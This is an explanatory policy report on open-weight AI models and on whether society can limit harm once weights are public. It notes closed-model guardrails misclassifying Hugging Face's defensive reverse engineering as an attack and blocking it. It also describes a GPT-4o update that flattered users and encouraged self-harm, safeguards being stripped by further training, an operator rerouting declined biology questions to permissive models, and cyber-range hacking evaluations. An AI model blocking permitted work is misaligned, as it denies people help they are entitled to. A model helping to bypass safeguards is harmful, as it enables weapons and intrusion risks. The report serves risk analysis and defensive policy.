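# Can society contain the harm once dangerous AI model weights are public?

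## What control is lost when model weights become public

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor how they use it and withdraw their access. Most of the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published models for download, as has OpenAI on a smaller scale.

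Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and people have argued for years about what follows from that. The argument intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, and that dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the government to leave such models unrestricted. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, did not sign. If a public model can help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, its developer cannot take that help back. The harder question, beyond trade and market share, is whether anyone else can prevent the resulting harm or repair it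 afterwards.

### What weights are

A language model's weights are billions of stored numbers. To predict what text should come next, software converts a user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. By the end, the weights hold what the model has learned about subjects from grammar to chemistry.

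Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Someone who downloads a published model pays only for the computers to run it and can pass the files on to others.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Journalists often call these models "open source", which overstates what most developers release. The omissions hardly limit misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to run and change the model. Licences do little to prevent misuse either. Meta's terms forbade military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

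### What the developer of a closed model can do

The developer of a closed model has several ways to try to stop someone from using it to make a virus more contagious. It can train the model to refuse such requests. Because every request passes through its servers, it can also run a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It can keep records, search them for patterns that no single request would reveal, and close the user's account. If the model itself behaves badly, the developer can replace it for every user at once or switch it off.

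Publishing the weights ends nearly all of this control. When people run the model on their own computers, the developer receives no requests to read and has no accounts to close. The classifier is a separate program that users can leave out. The developer can still train the model to decline dangerous requests before releasing it, but anyone who holds the weights can remove its built-in safeguards with enough further training, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Some people rent an open model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer could ask such hosts to watch for misuse. But the developer would depend on the hosts' goodwill, and the hosts could not monitor copies on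 private machines.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make people replace the copies they had already downloaded.

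### What Anthropic saw, and what it could do

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest public account of a developer using these powers against possible biological misuse. It describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts it found but did not claim that anyone intended harm. The people involved were working scientists, and the same research could also lead to vaccines or treatments.

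In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research (altering an organism to give it a new or stronger biological property) at a military research institute, to change how well the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's staff investigated and found a platform that routed traffic through the United States for dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected.

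If the scientists had been running a downloaded model, the developer would not have blocked a request, and there would have been no investigation. Losing the ability to see how a model is used comes before all the other losses of control, because a developer cannot ban a user for activity it cannot see.

The same account shows how badly closed control can fail. The platform's operator returned within days under new identities and rewrote the service so that biology questions Claude would decline went to more permissive models. In two other cases, both involving toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge novel compounds with medical uses. The classifiers worked better against a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. They confined the work to Anthropic's weakest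 models, and the company estimated that Claude's contribution was mostly clerical.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The company also has a stake in the comparison. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign the July letter, and so the only one defending a closed business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. But if Anthropic were only promoting closed models, it would probably have left out the operator who came back within days. The scale of routine enforcement is easier to establish. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, though this figure covers every kind of violation and gives little indication of how many were dangerous.

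The same September account describes a case in Mali that involved both closed and open models. A subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to write the software for a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the subscriber's account, which ended the engineering help, but the platform kept running because it relied on language models installed on its operators' own premises.

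### The limits that remain

Even after publication, hardware limits who can run the largest models. They need more memory and processing power than a home computer has, so users must buy specialised machines or rent them from a cloud provider, which the authorities can pressure. Among the ten text-generation models that people downloaded most in July 2025 from Hugging Face, the main public repository, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. Small models need less hardware, and Kapoor and colleagues observed in 2024 that many prominent image generators already ran on an iPhone or a MacBook.

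Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the ability or motive to strip a model's safeguards, and worry mainly about the determined few. But the skill required offers less protection than it seems to, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. People have already adapted image generators to produce sexual pictures of particular individuals, and non-experts can use the adapted versions.

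The hardware and skill needed to use a public model slow some people down, but nobody controls these barriers. A developer cannot raise them when it learns of an abuse, and they tend to fall over time.

### Marginal risk

How much a release matters depends on its marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the extent to which an open model raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. An open model that recites facts about a pathogen adds almost no risk when the same facts are on Wikipedia, even if its output looks alarming.

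To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues ask an analyst to identify a specific threat and the people likely to pose it, then establish how much of that harm already happens and what already limits it. Only then should the analyst look for evidence that open models make things worse. The analyst should also judge how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the danger.

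Open models that can search for software flaws and open image generators are equally impossible to recall, but Kapoor and colleagues judged their marginal risks differently. They judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low because attackers had long had such tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no good evidence of criminals succeeding with open ones. They judged the risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, but open image generators let people with no training make them, and the developers' guardrails were easy to bypass.

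The judgement about software dates from February 2024 and rested on two assumptions stated in the paper. The first was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and the second was that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The second now looks doubtful. In its September 2026 account, Anthropic described individual operators using Claude to run campaigns against many victims. It estimated that a year earlier the same work would have taken many skilled people. Those operators used a closed model, but an open model of similar ability would presumably have served them equally well.

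How much control a release gives up also depends on what it is compared with. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recounts OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in risky biology, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. By that comparison, the release put nearly the same ability beyond anyone's control. But it added little compared with DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already public and performed about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could still add some new biological capability, and OpenAI released the model.

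Measuring each release against the last one can hide how small increases in risk add up, as Bengio and colleagues point out. If each of ten successive releases makes an attack 5 per cent more likely than it was before, every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was minor, but the attack ends up 63 per cent more likely than at the start. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but society also has to keep track of the total. Marginal risk alone also can't settle whether to publish, because it leaves out what people gain from openness.

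### What people gain from open weights

Public weights let people adapt a model to a minority language or a medical note-taking system without asking its developer, and let a hospital run it without sending patient data to another company. Researchers can study the model's internals and repeat an experiment years later, when a company might have retired a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues concede that missing training data limits some of this research. When firms build on many different models, a single flaw is also less likely to bring all of them down.

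Open-weight models can help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation, but the guardrails on Claude and other closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company turned to open-weight models instead. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026.

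### Recall, use and harm

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Hugging Face or GitHub can take down a listing, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded the files keep them and can share them directly.

Some limits on the use of a model remain after its weights become public. Hosting companies can turn customers away, courts can punish people who distribute versions made for abuse, and the largest models need machines that few people own.

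Whether anyone can limit the harm depends mostly on things that have nothing to do with AI, so a person can use a model exactly as they please and still fail to hurt anyone. Someone with a model's advice on building a virus still needs materials and a laboratory, and someone with an AI-written program for breaking into a computer needs a computer with the matching flaw.

Restoring control over a public model can only mean limiting its use or its harm, and the developer no longer controls either. That work falls to hosts, police, DNA manufacturers, software maintainers and doctors, most of whom had no say in the release.

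A common argument skips over all these people. In its bare form it goes:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
2. Some people will use the model to try to cause harm.
3. Therefore the harm is irreversible.

The conclusion does not follow, because "irreversible" describes copies of a file in the first line and events in the world in the third. The argument would be valid with an added premise, such as that nobody can stop those attempts in time by means outside the model, or repair the damage they do. But that premise is about vaccines, software updates, laboratories and courts, so facts about the weights cannot establish it.

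In the July post, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could let attackers quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the Covid-19 vaccines. The companies behind the July letter take the opposite view of computer security, arguing that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and that open release provides them. Each side may be right about its own example. Amodei proposes to settle such questions by rigorous testing before release. That would help, but testing a model measures only what an attacker gains from it. How long a country takes to make and distribute a vaccine has to be established separately.

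Published weights cannot be recalled, so the burden on defenders is permanent. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which gives defenders a little warning, but they cannot shut the capability off after publication. If a country screens orders for dangerous DNA for five years and then lets the programme lapse, the old model will be as useful to an attacker as it was on the day of its release.

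## Where society can intervene between a public model and a harm

If the burden on defenders is permanent, they need to know where they can act. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from an AI system to the damage it does into five steps:

1. Development: someone builds a system with a particular capability.
2. Diffusion: the system becomes available to users.
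3. Use: someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or by accident.
4. Initial harm: the use leads to a first harmful event. If the harm is deliberate, this is the first success of the attacker's plan.
5. Impact: further damage follows, such as deaths, financial losses or a weaker national defence.

Before a release, a developer or a government can act on a model's development and diffusion. The developer can, for example, leave hazardous material out of the training data, or keep the model on its own servers and admit only customers it has vetted. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures capability-modifying interventions. Publishing the weights ends both opportunities for that model. But a model trained without virology material will still have little virology knowledge after release.

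Once a model's weights are public, society's remaining option is adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking the capability and its spread as given. They sort adaptive measures by the step each one interrupts. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence makes it less likely that a harmful use leads to the initial harm, and remedy limits the impact after that harm happens.

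Societies would need to adapt even if every developer tried to keep its weights private. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request. Training is also getting cheaper, so publishing weights brings forward a problem that would probably have arisen anyway. Computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

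### A phishing attack, step by step

Spear phishing means sending a deceptive message written for one particular person. Bernardi and colleagues imagine a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to a company's staff, hoping to get sensitive files. If a message works, the break-in is the initial harm. The impact is the damage that follows. If the company makes arms, for example, the criminal might sell its files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

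To avoid the attack, the company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find. The state can also prosecute attackers. Punishment comes after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance because it deters future attackers.

If the messages go out anyway, the company can train staff to recognise them and install software that flags suspicious ones. It can also let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, so that an attacker who fools one employee still does not get the plans.

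If the attacker still gets the plans, false documents that the company has placed among the real ones can limit the damage. Governments can also make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for the foreign state. That helps because a buyer often needs the engineers' unwritten know-how as well as the documents.

All of these measures work outside the model. They would help just as much against a criminal who used a closed model or wrote the messages by hand, so an attacker couldn't get around them by switching tools.

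Remedies vary widely with the kind of harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* discusses phishing for money instead of secrets, where insurance or a compensation scheme can return everything the victim lost. Payment cannot make a stolen weapon design secret again. Remedies also need early preparation. For example, false documents meant to mislead a thief have to be on the server before the break-in.

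The boundaries between the steps are partly a matter of choice. Bernardi and colleagues advise starting from the harm one cares about and working out the other steps from there. Requiring a colleague's approval counts as remedy if the harm is the theft of a single password, because it takes effect after the theft, but as defence if the harm is the loss of the plans. The label hardly matters when people are looking for useful measures, but it matters when they add up their protections, because they can easily count one measure twice.

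### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of three steps. People first identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens. They then work out possible responses and compare them. Finally, they put the best ones in place and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to keep this cycle going.

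Two US research agencies, DARPA for the military and ARPA-H for health, expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread, so they paid for work to harden infrastructure before that happened.

Publishing a model's weights makes the first step harder. Bernardi and colleagues list several sources of early information: reports on large training runs, tests before deployment, data on how people use a model, and incident reports. The developer of an open-weight model has little usage data to share, so defenders depend mostly on tests before release and incidents after it, and incidents are often hard to trace to AI. Harm from smoking has much simpler causes, yet society took decades to act after people widely understood the danger.

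The third step took those decades. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to poor communication between governments, companies and the public, institutions that lack the money or skill to act, and countries that fail to coordinate. A developer can help by releasing a model in stages, which lengthens the adaptation buffer, the time between when people first see a dangerous capability in a restricted model and when it becomes widely available.

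Road safety shows that adaptation can work on a large scale. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* credits seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, along with speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But by then cars had been spreading for most of a century, and many people had died. If society adapted to AI that slowly, its defences would be against models that developers had already replaced many times.

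### The comparison with climate change

Bernardi and colleagues compare this division of labour with climate policy. Cutting emissions tackles climate change at its source, as capability-modifying interventions tackle AI risk. Adaptation, such as building flood defences and planting different crops, limits the damage from the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. They give no equivalent figure for AI, but judge that work on the most advanced systems focuses heavily on the models themselves.

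The comparison with climate change is useful mainly because few people think that flood defences are a reason to stop cutting emissions, or the reverse. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge some of its limits: AI changes faster, its effects could be very large, and the path from use to harm is often less direct.

Adapting to public models differs from adapting to climate change in two other ways. A country that has emitted too much can still slow the warming by emitting less next year, but a developer that has released a dangerous model can only be more careful with the next one. Attackers also adapt to defenses, unlike rising seas. People who send phishing messages test them against the filters, so a filter that works well today will probably work less well next year even if nobody releases a better model. Defenders therefore have to keep paying for adaptation just to maintain the same protection.

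### Expected harm as a product

How much adaptation would be enough? One way to answer is to estimate the harm from a given kind of attack over a year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Combining the first two gives a simpler formula:

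expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the same three quantities to estimate the yearly risk from people trying to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the chance of success, and remedy reduces the loss per success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 phishing attempts a year against a town's businesses, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs 50,000 dollars. A developer then publishes a model that makes phishing messages so easy to write that attempts grow tenfold.

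| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success (dollars) | Expected harm (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,000 | 2% | 50,000 | 1 million |
| After it, with no new defences | 10,000 | 2% | 50,000 | 10 million |
| After it, with all three factors cut to 46.4% | 4,640 | 0.93% | 23,200 | about 1 million |

To return the harm to its level before the release, the town has to divide the product by ten. If avoidance, defence and remedy contribute equally, each has to cut its factor to about 46 per cent of its level after the release, because 0.464 × 0.464 × 0.464 is roughly 0.1. If nothing can remedy the harm, as with a death, the other two factors each have to fall to about 32 per cent. If only one kind of measure is available, it has to cut its factor by 90 per cent.

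A real release would probably change more than the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and found that no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. If the new model also doubled the chance of success, harm would grow twentyfold, and the three factors would each have to fall to 37 per cent of their original level to offset the increase.

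*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* makes the much narrower assumption that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes, with the number of attempts held fixed. The developer of a closed model can then argue that getting round its safeguards would take an attacker more time than the model saves. That argument fails for a public model once someone has published a version without safeguards.

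The formula is more reliable than the numbers currently available for it. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, and tried using language models in the role of experts for all nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the models' probability estimates were broadly similar to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They also had no benchmark for social engineering, the skill of deceiving people, so their evidence is especially weak for phishing.

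### When defences fail together

Multiplying the three cuts assumes that the defences work independently, which they often don't. Suppose a spam filter stops 90 per cent of phishing messages, and trained staff catch 90 per cent of those shown to them in a test. The messages that pass the filter are likely to be the more convincing ones, so staff may catch only half of them. Five messages in 100 would then get through, rather than the one in 100 that multiplying the two rates gives. To avoid this mistake, Murray and colleagues asked their experts to judge each step of an attack on the assumption that the attacker had already completed the previous one.

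Defences can also fail at the same time. Suppose each of the town's three defences is out of action for a tenth of the year, and the factor it controls returns to its higher level during that time. If the failures are independent, all three are down together for only about nine hours a year, and expected harm is about 1.4 million dollars. If all three always fail together, harm runs at ten times the old rate for more than five weeks a year, and expected harm is 1.9 million dollars. Testing the defences one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each is equally reliable in both cases.

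Defences can fail together for several reasons, the simplest being that they share equipment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications, costing the country more than a billion Australian dollars. Such an outage hampers the police who deter fraud and the banks that reverse it at the same time.

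Shared AI models create a similar problem. If a company's spam filter and its bank's fraud checks both rely on the same open-weight model, a message that gets past one may well get past the other. Attackers can also download that model and test messages on it in private.

A large enough increase in attempts can also raise the other two factors, though the formula treats the three as separate numbers. A bank that can investigate 100 frauds a week might recover most of the money. If 1,000 arrive, most victims wait while the thieves move the money out of reach, so the loss per success rises with the number of successes.

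### A release threshold that depends on society

If harm depends this much on defences outside the model, a developer deciding whether to publish should arguably take those defences into account. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, propose exactly this. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. They ask developers to consider four things:

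- Deployment environment: where and under what rules people will use the model, and who oversees that use. Publishing the weights makes this far more varied, and lets users strip out labels that identify AI-generated content.
- Threat source: who or what could cause the harm. For misuse, this ranges from ordinary users who rely on jailbreaks other people have published to teams with resources comparable to the developer's.
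- Enabling capability: what the model makes possible without extra safeguards. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues measure what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by training them further.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand harm from AI and recover from it. They mention public education about misinformation, cybersecurity and mandatory checks on DNA orders.

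The deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability determine how much risk a release creates. Societal resilience determines how much risk society can absorb, and a release crosses the threshold when it creates more than that. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one society but not in another, or become acceptable once defences improve. Because publication widens the range of settings and possible attackers, Tse and colleagues want open-weight models to reach the threshold at a lower level of capability than closed ones.

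Developers then sort the model into one of three zones. They publish the weights in full in the green zone, restrict access or release the model in stages in the yellow zone, and suspend the release in the red zone. Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, Tse and colleagues say the wider ecosystem has to respond, which in practice means adaptation.

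The proposal improves on a threshold based on capability alone, which would lead to the same decision whether or not anyone had built defences. It also considers how open models strengthen defenders. But Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement without giving a test for each of the four dimensions, so two developers could apply the framework honestly to the same model and disagree. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in publishing models, and resilience is the easiest of the four dimensions for a developer to be optimistic about, because measuring it is not the developer's job.

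### Who measures resilience, and where

Tse and colleagues do not say who is responsible. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a method, proposing to judge a country by three sets of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as the state of the health system. Coping capacity covers what a country can do immediately after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as security standards. Even the definition of "resilience" varies between these works. Bernardi and colleagues mean the ability to keep adapting, while Tse and colleagues mean the ability to withstand harm and recover. A country with an excellent planning office but no spare hospital beds would do well on the first definition and badly on the second.

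Gandhi and colleagues tried their method on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They chose a country they knew well and where they expected good data, but the data was patchy and often out of date. They did not attempt an overall score. They had no baseline, since nobody has defined how much resilience is enough, and many of their sources were rankings that only compare countries with each other.

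Country rankings could be misleading. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15 per cent of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024. The 2021 Global Health Security Index ranks Australia second in the world for oversight of research that could be misused, but with a score of only 50 per cent. According to the index, Australia did not require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it. In one assessment, Claude graded Australia's national plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents B- against a NATO standard. A developer is unlikely to find better evidence for most other countries, since Australia is rich and has good public records.

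The framework also refers to "the receiving society", but people all over the world can download the weights. A phishing gang might live in one country and rob a company in another, so avoidance depends on the gang's local police and remedy on the victim's bank. Tse and colleagues do not say whose resilience should count. If developers went by the least prepared country, they could publish very few capable models. Going by their own country would impose risks on people whose defences they had not examined. Either way, they would be judging society's resilience only as it was on the day of release.

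Developers could still use the idea without an overall score, by asking about the defences that matter for a particular model. Before publishing a model that helps people design viruses, a developer could find out which countries require DNA suppliers to check their orders. Gandhi and colleagues answered that question for Australia using a published index, though they could not say how resilient the country was overall.

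## How much time defenders have, and what a delay buys them

How well a society withstands a release of dangerous model weights depends partly on how much warning it had. The adaptation buffer is the time before a dangerous capability spreads from closed to public models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that people should use this time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

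Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly forecast that a model will have the capability, which can be before any model has it. She thought it had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. She suggests, in rough terms and as a non-expert, that governments could use the time to help the companies that run critical infrastructure rework their security, to stockpile protective equipment, and to expand the monitoring of disease outbreaks. Many of her suggestions don't involve AI.

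### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Although training the best model in the world costs more every year, matching an existing model costs less every year because chips improve, researchers find more efficient methods, and developers can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

Toner builds her case on this difference. A government can find out who is closest to a breakthrough by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop novices from getting help with smallpox, it has to restrict a particular level of AI ability that keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon shrank every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

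She writes that AI often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a gaming chip in a laptop. The evidence suggests it can be faster. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

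Running costs fall too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open model through other hosts, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

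### The dispute over nonproliferation

Toner was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. As she describes it, they want to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious actors indefinitely by having governments track advanced chips, having developers guard their weights against theft, and using technical safeguards to make models less likely to help with attacks. They deal with rivalry between the great powers separately.

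Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind this. She agrees that AI could make hacking power grids or releasing new pathogens much easier, that some people would try, that current defences could not reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she disputes the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the danger. As the capability gets cheaper, the authorities would have to watch more people and would still catch a smaller share of them. She expects the result to be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

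Toner is equally critical of open-source advocates who only show that a restriction would fail, since this protects no one from the attack the restriction was meant to prevent. She therefore supports restrictions that delay the spread of a capability, such as the current practice in which closed developers keep new models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, because defenders can start preparing earlier.

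The two sides may disagree less than their language suggests. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two, partly because they expect AI to advance so fast that a longer delay wouldn't matter. Some worry mainly about AI systems escaping human control, which her argument leaves aside.

People still disagree about whether defences will be ready before restrictions fail. Toner gives good reasons to think that no restriction on a fixed capability can last, but she admits this doesn't establish that defenders will finish in time. Several threats could arrive at once, infrastructure operators could be very slow to change, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking. An extra year of restrictions could be worth even serious drawbacks if the attack would kill millions and the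 defence is nearly ready. If the defence is ten years away, the extra year achieves little unless people use it to speed up the work.

Toner thinks defenders can, to some extent, stay ahead by using the newest closed models against attackers who have older ones, and she lists this as one use of the buffer. One reply to her is that defenders can always stay ahead this way. But even after a strong model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital remains vulnerable until it installs the repair.

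### How far public models trail

The open-weight lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, is a rough estimate of the buffer. Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for the period since January, or eight points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

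A general average is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill, so AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

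The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the main range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking. So the upper figure of seven months applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it used only a few. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated both open models, since it did not tune them for the tests. It warns against applying the result to skills other than hacking.

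The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also placed the model's hacking ability level with the closed frontier of February 2026, four months earlier, and its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By CAISI's measure, public models trailed further in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index of hacking skills in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on it, scored where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months before. Because the organisations use different tests, the later figure does not show that the hacking lag has widened since AISI's report, but it does make it harder to claim that the lag is shrinking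 steadily.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, because developers can train on them or on similar material. CAISI found GLM-5.2 twelve percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known public test of software repair, and nineteen behind on a software test that CAISI had never published. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public and private benchmarks more widely and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's general figure, the lag would be nearer eight months than four. Benchmarks could also overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

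### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 to the public in late July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. In one test, Kimi K3 had to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It never produced the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, whereas the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

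The assessment also used The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a small corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Within a fixed budget, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the most capable closed models step 28.5.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The first model to complete it was Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview, in results that AISI reported in April, so by that measure the lag was under four months. But the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts, so Kimi K3 had not caught up on reliability. One success in ten is also weak evidence, since the true success rate could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

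An attacker who can rerun a cheap model may not need it to be reliable. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. A real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, an article about the safety organisation SaferAI and the GLM models, overstates open-weight AI's progress on capability. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI all found that it is months behind the frontier. The title's claim about safety fits CAISI's results better. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks without an obvious malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American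 models CAISI tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

### When the public could have an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra

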